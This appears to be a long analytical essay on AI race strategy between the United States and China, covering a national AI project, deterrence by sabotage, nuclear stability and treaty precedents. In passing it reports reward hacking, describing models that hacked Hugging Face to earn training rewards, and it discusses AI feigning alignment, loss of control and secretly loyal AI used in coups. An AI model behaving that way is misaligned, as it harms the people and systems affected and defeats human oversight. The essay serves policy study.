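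Aschenbrenner also claims that some form of government project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this, pointing out that private firms developed electricity and governments remain customers, even though every modern army depends on it. The comparison is weaker if AI can act on its own or help its owner seize power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected a Manhattan Project for AI to become a pressing question in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and so far the government has tightened its supervision without taking over.

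Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think the winner should share the benefits, but on different terms. Aschenbrenner would first form a close alliance with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In exchange they would give up their own projects and accept safety rules. Once China could see that it had lost, it would get a similar deal, including a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs.

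In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it for military superiority. The entente would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. This would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off taking the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

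The Chinese government could probably accept Aschenbrenner's terms more easily than Amodei's, because Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference would protect its rule, while Amodei's campaign for democracy would threaten it. Under either offer, though, it would have to trust a rival that no longer needed to keep its word. Barnett and Scher think binding commitments to share benefits are probably technically infeasible at present, which leaves non-binding promises.

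In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security. Amodei himself has since put more weight on the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says it is deeply unclear whether political and social systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his worry that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong.

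### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher list seven failures in roughly the order they might occur. Any one would stop the project from reaching its goal, and many would be catastrophic.

1. **The lead is too small.** China might simply overtake the United States. To survive this, the project needs enough compute and good enough methods to stay ahead until the end, with time left over for safety work. It also has to stop rivals from copying its progress. Theft is the obvious way to copy, but a competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation.

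2. **Dangerous capabilities spread.** Terrorists or rogue states might get a model that helps them make biological weapons. The project has to keep its weights from small, reckless groups as well as from China, and it has to make sure that nobody else releases an equally dangerous model. It also needs some luck with algorithms, since better ones let people do more with ordinary hardware.

3. **A war breaks out.** Russia might threaten nuclear war to prevent an American intelligence explosion, or sabotage between the United States and China might escalate. The project survives if its rivals don't notice what is happening, don't believe it matters, can't stop it, or accept American assurances. Secrecy makes the last of these harder, because a rival that cannot see into a project has little reason to believe promises about it.

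4. **The technology reaches a limit.** Further progress might need more compute than the United States owns, or automated research might bring smaller and smaller gains. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might also fall short of human intelligence. The project needs none of these limits to apply before it reaches a decisive capability. This is the mildest failure on the list. It would waste a great deal of money and could still provoke rivals, but it would not by itself put anyone in danger.

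5. **The AI is misaligned.** Alignment might be too hard for anyone to solve in time, or fairly easy but botched in the rush. The project needs methods that work on systems more capable than the people testing them. It also has to notice when those methods fail, although an advanced system could pretend convincingly to share its makers' goals. And its leaders must be willing to stop when the evidence looks bad and a rival is close behind.

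6. **Superintelligence brings no decisive advantage.** Nuclear deterrence might hold, or rivals might disrupt the new weapons before they were ready. It is also possible that no technology could do what the plan requires. For the project to succeed, superintelligence has to produce something that lets one state overrule a nuclear power at a cost its own citizens would accept.

7. **Government fails.** A president, general or project director might use the AI to seize power. Officials might fear such abuse so much that they never use the AI at all, or the measures needed to secure the world might be too invasive for voters to accept. The project has to be strong enough to enforce its terms abroad while courts, legislators or other institutions can still restrain it at home.

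A long list of conditions is worrying even when each one seems likely to be met, as the rough calculation below shows. The numbers are invented. Each is the chance that the project avoids one failure, given that it has avoided the earlier ones.

| Failure avoided | A supporter's guess | A sceptic's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a lead | 90% | 70% |
| Proliferation | 90% | 80% |
| War | 90% | 70% |
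| Technical limits | 90% | 80% |
| Misalignment | 80% | 30% |
| No decisive advantage | 80% | 30% |
| Failure of government | 90% | 60% |
| **All seven** | **about 38%** | **about 2%** |

The supporter thinks no single failure has more than a one-in-five chance, yet gives the whole project less than an even chance of success. The sceptic's estimate is about twenty times lower, mostly because the two differ on misalignment and decisive advantage. Evidence about these two steps would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than evidence about the others.

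The steps affect one another, so estimating each one's probability separately and then multiplying would be wrong. For example, protecting the lead and preventing proliferation both depend on good security, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each had an 80% chance and both depended entirely on security, the chance of achieving both would be 80%, whereas multiplying would give 64%.

Other steps work against each other, so multiplying their average probabilities overstates the chance that both succeed. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress gives a 90% chance of a decisive advantage and a 30% chance of alignment, while slow progress gives 10% and 90%. The chance of getting both is then 27% if progress is fast and 9% if it is slow, or 18% overall. Multiplying the average chances, 50% and 60%, would give 30%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan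 Trap* that the real situation is like this, because only extremely rapid progress would give a decisive military advantage, and it would also make loss of control most likely.

The total also doesn't show what happens if the project fails. Technical limits might leave the world roughly as it was, while misalignment might kill everyone, so anyone judging the project needs to know how likely each kind of failure is.

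### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are central to the dispute over decisive advantage, because a government that can destroy its attacker's cities does not have to accept the attacker's terms, however good the attacker's AI is.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove this protection. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and mouse-sized drones could slip in and disable a rival's nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He believes a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and even a few months might be enough. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows for a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems.

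The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that even with artificial general intelligence, a state would find it extremely hard to remove a nuclear rival's ability to destroy its cities. A threatened state has many countermeasures, including some that need no advanced AI. For example, it could smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, where missile defence could not stop them. Swarms of intelligent drones might win battles, but invading a country that could still destroy some of the attacker's cities would remain very dangerous. Fearon therefore sees no reason to panic about who builds artificial general intelligence first.

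Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so more often than not at least one weapon would survive. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust a calculation, quite possibly one made by the AI itself. The 37% figure would be much too low, however, if a single cyberattack could disable the command system behind all 100 weapons.

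Rendall and his co-authors reply that speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. They also reject Fearon's suggestion that nobody can usefully define something currently beyond human imagination, arguing that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. This is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but a much weaker reason for a government to base its plans on getting one.

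Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it would not necessarily dominate one at level 29. A decisive advantage may therefore require a very large lead. They argue that a large lead is hard to get because progress at the frontier may become more expensive while catching up stays cheap, rivals can steal the leading model, and a rival that fears domination can sabotage or bomb data centres.

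An intelligence explosion could still quickly give one state a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would not hold the advantage. They admit that their arguments are not conclusive, since developers might greatly improve their security and rivals might hesitate to attack.

They then use a simple game to show how these doubts change the case for racing. At first, each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because of their doubts about decisive advantage.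 A country that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing.

The result depends heavily on the second cut. If it lowered the payoff for racing alone to 3.5 instead of 3, racing alone would still beat mutual restraint and the dilemma would return. Even with their numbers, a country certain that its rival will race scores higher by racing too, although they take no position on whether it should. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

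According to a LawAI commentary on nuclear deterrence, the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and if deterrence fails, international security is in grave danger whoever wins. The second outcome could still attract a government that would rather have the power to defeat deterrence than face a rival that has it. But deterrence seems more likely to survive, at least against an attack that must destroy a large, well-protected arsenal quickly and completely. The winner might then be much richer and better armed than its rivals but still unable to force a nuclear state to close its AI laboratories. That weakens any plan to win the race and then impose a halt on everyone.

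### Being overtaken, fighting a war, losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers of racing: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new.

The danger of being overtaken is greater if the race is avoidable. They too doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, but think American talk of a race could persuade it to start. An American project meant to prevent a Chinese victory might then prompt China to compete.

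War could start in several ways. AI speeds up military operations and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments also cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might enter a conflict expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, particularly while many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

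They argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because careful development takes longer. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws money and people away from it, and makes it harder for the United States and China to do it together. When several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one can decide for everyone. As evidence that current systems already break rules to earn training rewards, they cite investigations of the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The incident shows a fault in training, but not that a superintelligent system would try to take power.

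Rendall and colleagues also examine Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety. This depends on China not attacking before the United States finished, on Washington then being able to intimidate or disarm the Chinese government without unbearable losses, and on the US government wanting to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to. A later president might, but the other two assumptions would remain doubtful under any president.

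Some safety work could continue even during a race. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share alignment solutions. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### One project or several?

Aschenbrenner wants one government project partly because he thinks a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and a company's internal rules are a weak defence against that. Courts, elections and a military sworn to the constitution have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He would add safeguards, such as Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials. Barnett and Scher oppose the project but agree that centralising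 could lengthen the American lead and may be crucial for the state to keep its monopoly on violence.

In 2024, Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at the Oxford organisation Forethought, tentatively judged that a single Western project would be bad because they worried about concentrated power, though they found its overall effect very unclear. One project would end the race between Western companies, though it might compete harder with China. It might have better security, but it would be a more attractive target.

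*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), their later work with Lukas Finnveden, explains how a small group might take over a country. Every coup so far has needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Advanced AI could do their work without refusing. The risk is greatest when AI systems are loyal to one leader, when someone has secretly trained them to be loyal, or when only a few people have access to the most powerful ones. A secret government project could easily meet all these conditions. A private company could too, so keeping development private is not enough to prevent a coup. Aschenbrenner fears foreign dictators, but Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that an American monopoly could also help a domestic one.

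A government could also take partial control of AI companies, an option between a single national project and an open market. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, argues that the US government is unlikely to take full ownership of these companies and expects it to gain control gradually through security rules, contracts, oversight of management and limits on who may use the models. The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than they fit a sudden Manhattan Project. Gradual control leaves several companies operating, which spreads power, but it can also make responsibility unclear. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars for a joint laboratory, but it might never vote on a collection of contracts and security directives that together had a similar effect.

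Barnett and Scher note that centralising could make it easier for a government to stop domestic development, because it would have only one project to close. But that project's leaders would have the most to lose from closing it, and they might control the strongest AI in the country. A safer arrangement would leave the power to stop the project with people outside it and give more than one institution access to its models. Both measures would slow the project, so its leaders would probably resist them if they thought China was close.

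### How a Chinese project would differ

Any description of a Chinese project involves guesswork, since there is no public sign of one. The seven failures would also apply to it, but some would matter more and others less.

A Chinese project would start from behind. Aschenbrenner forecasts that China would catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He noted in 2024 that China had added electricity capacity over the previous decade about equal to the United States' total. He also estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave two to three times less performance for its price than an equivalent Nvidia chip. A government willing to pay extra could accept this if its factories could make enough chips, which was uncertain. Exporters in the United States and its allies could still slow China down more than China could slow them.

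Beijing would probably find it easier to bring in the companies, since the Communist Party already has considerable influence over large private firms. A Chinese project could also get further before foreign governments noticed it, because there would be fewer journalists, lawsuits and open legislative hearings to expose it. The same secrecy would keep its engineers' warnings from reaching the public.

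The risk to government would also differ. In the United States, the main fear is that a project would destroy democratic checks. In China, a project might permanently entrench a party that already faces few checks, and Aschenbrenner expects AI surveillance and robotic police to remove the remaining threat of revolt. The party might instead see superintelligence as a danger to its own control and restrict it, a possibility Aschenbrenner mentions but would not plan on. A party with that fear might be more willing to discuss a halt than its position in the race suggests.

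China would probably find it harder to gain a decisive advantage, because the United States has several times as many nuclear warheads, some of them on submarines at sea. China's quickest way forward would be to steal a model that could already automate AI research from an American project with poor security. Aschenbrenner warns that China could then start its own intelligence explosion and finish first by being less cautious.

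## When rivals hold each other back by threats of sabotage

A state that expects to lose a race to superintelligence can try to stop the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, on this possibility. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

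### Why a trailing state might prefer sabotage

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is well behind. The Americans could use it to dominate China, or they could lose control of it and endanger everyone, including China. Waiting looks bad either way, so the Chinese government might prefer to disrupt the project even at some risk of war.

American promises of good behaviour would do little to change this, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for stronger assurances, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. Delaney considers the same idea in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* but suspects that the United States would not want to constrain itself so tightly.

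The threat could work without any sabotage. If Washington expects China to disrupt any project that passes a certain point, it has little reason to spend billions of dollars to reach it. China faces the same threat from the United States. Both would then keep their AI below that point, while ordinary uses continued. If one side ignored the warning, the other would respond in steps, from covert interference up to open attacks on data centres, with time to back down between steps.

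Hendrycks and his co-authors predict this situation and recommend making it more stable. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, splits the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is. The first, at about 70%, is that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second, at 60% if the first is true, is that China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. The third, at 60% if the first two are true, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three are true is therefore about 25%. The chance that the first two are true is 42%, so on these estimates China will probably refrain from serious sabotage. If China does attack, there is a 40% chance that the United States will carry on.

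### What the threat needs in order to work

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, applies the conditions that military strategists use for deterrence in general. Among these conditions, both sides must know what is forbidden, and nobody should be able to reach the dangerous capability without crossing that line. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He and Adam Khoja accept in their reply to critics that a line at "artificial general intelligence" would be much too vague.

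The threatening state must also be able to tell when its rival crosses the line. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the rival is using the chips inside to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. To find that out, a government needs spies, access to the rival's computers, or inspectors whom the rival has let in.

The threatening state must then be able to stop the rival's project, or at least delay it long enough to matter, and the rival must believe it would do so. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Escalating gradually from small acts of interference could show that China was serious.

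Threats of sabotage deter a government only if its expected losses from trying outweigh its expected gains. Suppose a government values winning at 100 points, would lose 10 points if sabotage ruined its project, and neither gains nor loses by not trying. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage pushes its chance of success below about 9%. If the rival also threatens to punish a failed attempt in other ways, adding 50 points to the loss, the government should give up at any chance below about 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why MIRI worries about the size of the prize. When the prize is world dominance, either sabotage must make failure almost certain or the rival must also threaten targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment, and they generally consider punishment more likely to escalate.

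Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, also object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked by a rival, so the threat gives it little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and it might choose slower and safer methods to avoid an attack. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage threats can slow a race, but it gives up some of the original hope that the threat alone would keep everyone below the line.

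Finally, deterrence works only if leaders respond to costs and benefits, though they need not be perfectly rational. A leader who believes their country is certain to be subjugated may accept almost any risk.

### Detection, response and breakout

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on speed. It holds only if a rival can detect a violation, decide what to do and act in less than the breakout time. Breakout time here means the time from the violation to a capability so strong that interference comes too late.

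| Case (invented numbers) | D | R | B | D + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible project, human researchers | 8 | 4 | 26 | 12 | 14 weeks to spare |
| Automated research | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 weeks too late |
| Hidden computing | 24 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 2 weeks too late |
| Automated research, earlier red line | 8 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 18 weeks to spare |

Automated research breaks the arrangement by shortening the breakout, and hidden computing does so by delaying detection. In the last row, the two states have set the red line 20 weeks earlier, for example by forbidding each other to assemble the computing power instead of forbidding its use for automated research. This restores the margin even though spying has not improved.

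Detection is partly luck, so a fixed D makes the calculation look more precise than it is. Suppose the rival's intelligence service has a 10% chance each week of spotting the violation. In the first case it has 21 weeks to spot it in time to respond, and its chance of doing so is about 89%. Automated research leaves it only five weeks and cuts the chance to about 41%. If the project also hides its computing so well that the weekly chance falls to 2%, the chance of timely detection is about 10%. A government with those odds might well decide to cheat, and its rival, knowing this, might attack on suspicion alone.

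Responding in steps also takes time. If the rival tries three measures and waits four weeks after each, R rises from 4 to 12. In the first case this still leaves six weeks to spare, but it would fail if breakout took 18 weeks. Gradual escalation makes deterrence safer, but it works only when breakout is slow.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence explosion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, whereas Abecassis worries that it might take only days to weeks. A well-prepared intelligence service could probably respond in time if it had months, but no government could respond within days. MIRI therefore recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states could adopt earlier lines if they had the means to check them. However, an early line would hold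 back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and it would make sabotage deterrence resemble an enforced halt.

### Red lines that nobody can see

AI will probably take over AI research gradually. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, and there is no clear point at which people stop being necessary. A state could exploit this by taking many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic deterrence theorists call salami slicing. A foreign government would have to judge the state's progress from outside, when even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and often improve models considerably after training.

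Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested that limit by taking down the US power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. But these examples involve sudden, hostile acts that the victim would notice at once. A gradual increase in the share of research that AI does is different, because a state might recognise it as intolerable only after the chance to respond had passed. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce this danger by having governments discuss particular developments as they occur, which seems sensible but requires fairly good relations between the two sides.

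AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, data centres and total compute are the easiest to track, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. A rival could therefore miss a decisive advance that needs little compute. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having developed it for considerably less than American frontier models cost, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

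A state can also mistake harmless activity for a threat. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage would then start a needless conflict. More spying would reduce such mistakes, but it might also speed up the race, because a spy who can report on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

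Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and so rely less on spies. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and under this plan it could detect them only after the threat had won it inspections. It would have to threaten something else, which amounts to blackmail. The plan is less circular than MIRI suggests, because espionage already gives governments a rough view of each other's projects, which might support a first, limited demand. Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race, even without a doctrine of sabotage. But under such a doctrine, officials would be expected to act on what they saw, so their errors would do more harm.

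### Hardened projects and the risk of war

Sabotage may not be able to stop a determined state. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier judgement, made with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that players in two tabletop exercises on superintelligence commonly had the two countries sabotage each other. This slowed both projects, but he had not seen a game in which it stopped AI development. Tabletop exercises are weak evidence about real wars, though the result agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who expect deterrence to slow AI without halting it permanently.

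Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics underestimate how exposed today's projects are. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily, and the chips come from fragile supply chains. Protecting all this would take so much time and effort that whoever did it would fall behind in the race. This reply is strong for the near future, but it would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if a government decided that protection was worth the delay.

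In this pathway, weak security invites theft, but security that a rival cannot penetrate frightens that rival. Barnett and Scher recognise that security has to stop terrorists but not rival spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other covert measures, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes, leaving both sides in a dangerously unstable position. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that a rival could take for a serious escalation.

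Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAD kept the peace because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side promises to attack first, on ambiguous evidence, and Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI also lacks other features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear way to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their scheme doesn't require retaliation or knowledge of the attacker, since its purpose is to disable a threatening project. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with a nuclear attack on American cities.

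Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence itself creates the temptation to attack, and that orderly threats are safer than improvised ones. The strength of their argument depends on what else states could do. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These plans would spread out and protect data centres, making MAIM harder to carry out, so a government could not fully pursue them alongside MAIM.

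Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no one gains complete dominance at any single moment. If he is right, resilience is the better policy and sabotage would be a needless provocation. But if an intelligence explosion could open a large gap within months, the trailing state would find it very hard to keep a promise not to attack.

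### Conjecture's model of an uncontrolled race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines the second possibility. It comes from researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It is a chain of reasoning about what states would want to do, and its summary gives no probabilities for the outcomes.

The model rests on the assumptions that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that AI can take over the main bottlenecks in AI research. The country with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. AI ability can also be turned into military power, so the country whose AI is best at AI research wins every important contest. The predicted result is a race with heavy state support and three possible endings: one superpower dominates the world, AI escapes control, or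 the superpowers go to war.

Unless a rival intervenes, the leader either wins the race or loses control of its AI. A trailing superpower that can see where the race is heading will at some point realise that it has one last chance to stop the leader, and in the model it will probably strike then. If the leader hides its progress well, or progress is hard to predict, the rival may not know when that point has come.

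Hendrycks and his co-authors think visibility promotes stability, but in this model it triggers the attack. The difference depends on whether the leader stops when its rival threatens it. If it does, both sides can watch each other in relative safety, but if it continues, better information mainly helps the rival decide when to attack. Delaney's estimate of a 60% chance that the United States would back down is a guess about what the leader would do.

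Middle powers fare badly in the model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's project by withholding equipment or chips, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten war, but its red line would be vague and it would have no smaller steps to take first, so others might not believe the threat. The remaining option is the paper's "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. For this to work, the superpower would have to finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence when nobody could force it to. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper from the same project, proposes that these countries instead form a binding agreement with each other, even if the superpowers at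 first stay out.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The model excludes effective agreements from the start, so it can't show that they are impossible. The growing lead depends on automated research continuing to produce gains and on rivals being unable to steal the leading model. The prediction of total dominance depends on superintelligence being able to defeat nuclear weapons, which Fearon and others doubt. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) treats the belief that the first country to build advanced AI gains overwhelming superiority as one of three competing expert views.

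If AI progress levels off before research is automated, the future becomes much harder to predict, according to the paper. It still predicts some dangers, including new weapons that upset nuclear deterrence, extreme concentration of wealth and power, and mass manipulation. Middle powers would lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies. For judging a halt, the model is most useful as a warning about what might happen if its assumptions hold and nobody reaches an agreement in time.

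### How two treaties steadied nuclear deterrence

Nuclear rivals did reach such agreements. By the late 1960s both superpowers were developing defences against missiles. A country with good enough defences could consider striking first, since it might survive the retaliation. Its rival would then build more missiles or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of two defensive sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they agreed to cut this to one site each. They deliberately remained vulnerable because this discouraged both of them from attacking.

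A similar agreement on AI might limit how heavily each side protects its largest data centres, or how much computing power it places beyond the other's reach. It would be harder to write because missile defences had one main purpose, while the security that keeps out a rival's saboteurs also keeps out criminals and terrorists.

Each side monitored compliance with the ABM Treaty using its own satellites and other surveillance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance or conceal what the treaty covered. A joint commission dealt with disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, which had never entered service. Although D and R, in the terms used above, were long, the six years of argument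 did no great harm because the radar was so slow to build that B was longer still.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, provided a more active form of inspection. Its members, eventually 34, could fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and other sensors over one another's entire territory at short notice, and they shared the pictures. Smaller countries without spy satellites could therefore check for themselves whether a neighbour was massing troops. Similar flights could find undeclared data centres by their size, power lines and cooling equipment, but they would reveal nothing about the software running inside and would easily miss a small group with a better algorithm.

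The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. Both treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, which would be a useful warning if a state left openly before starting a forbidden AI project. A state that secretly cheated would give no notice, and the old procedures would be too slow to deal with it. The ABM Treaty's commission had to meet at least twice a year, so an AI project with a ten-week breakout could start and finish between two sessions.

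## Measuring a national lead and the time it buys

A government that stops its own AI developers uses up its lead, because its rival keeps working. The pause has to end, or spread to the rival, before the rival catches up. Anyone planning a halt therefore needs to know how long the lead is and how quickly a rival could close it.

### Who stops first

Barnett and Scher consider three orders: the United States stops first, everyone stops at once, or other countries stop first.

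A domestic pause needs no foreign consent, so it could start soonest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The pause is meant both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback limits the risk to the United States, but a Chinese government that knew about it might draw out the talks while its own companies caught up. A domestic pause might also miss work that American AI companies do through foreign subsidiaries and contractors.

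If both countries stop together, neither loses its position, so this order suits a small lead. But development continues until they have agreed and each can check that the other has stopped.

Barnett and Scher also mention that forcing other countries to stop first might be politically easier for the United States. American politicians would not have to give up anything. China would have to stop with only a promise that the United States would follow, and would fall further behind in the meantime, so it would probably agree only under great pressure.

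Stopping first works if the lead is longer than the time needed to reach an agreement and set up verification. Barnett and Scher leave open how long that would take. The ABM Treaty talks took about two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, and no estimate below gives the United States that much time.

### Estimates of the American lead

Most public estimates measure how long ago the leader's released models were as good as the rival's are now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index of AI ability. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By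 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model comes out, so a single measurement is weak evidence of whether China is gaining.

It also measures a past delay, whereas a government planning a pause needs to know how long its rival will take to reach today's frontier. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model on 3 December, came out on 9 November. If an open model again took 64 days to catch up, it would match Fable 5.2 around 12 January 2027, only 40 days after Raschka's count.

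*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison using only cybersecurity tests. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This gap may be longer than Raschka's partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet out. But cybersecurity is closer to military power than a general index is, so a government may find the longer figure more useful.

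A model half a year behind can still do harm. In another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

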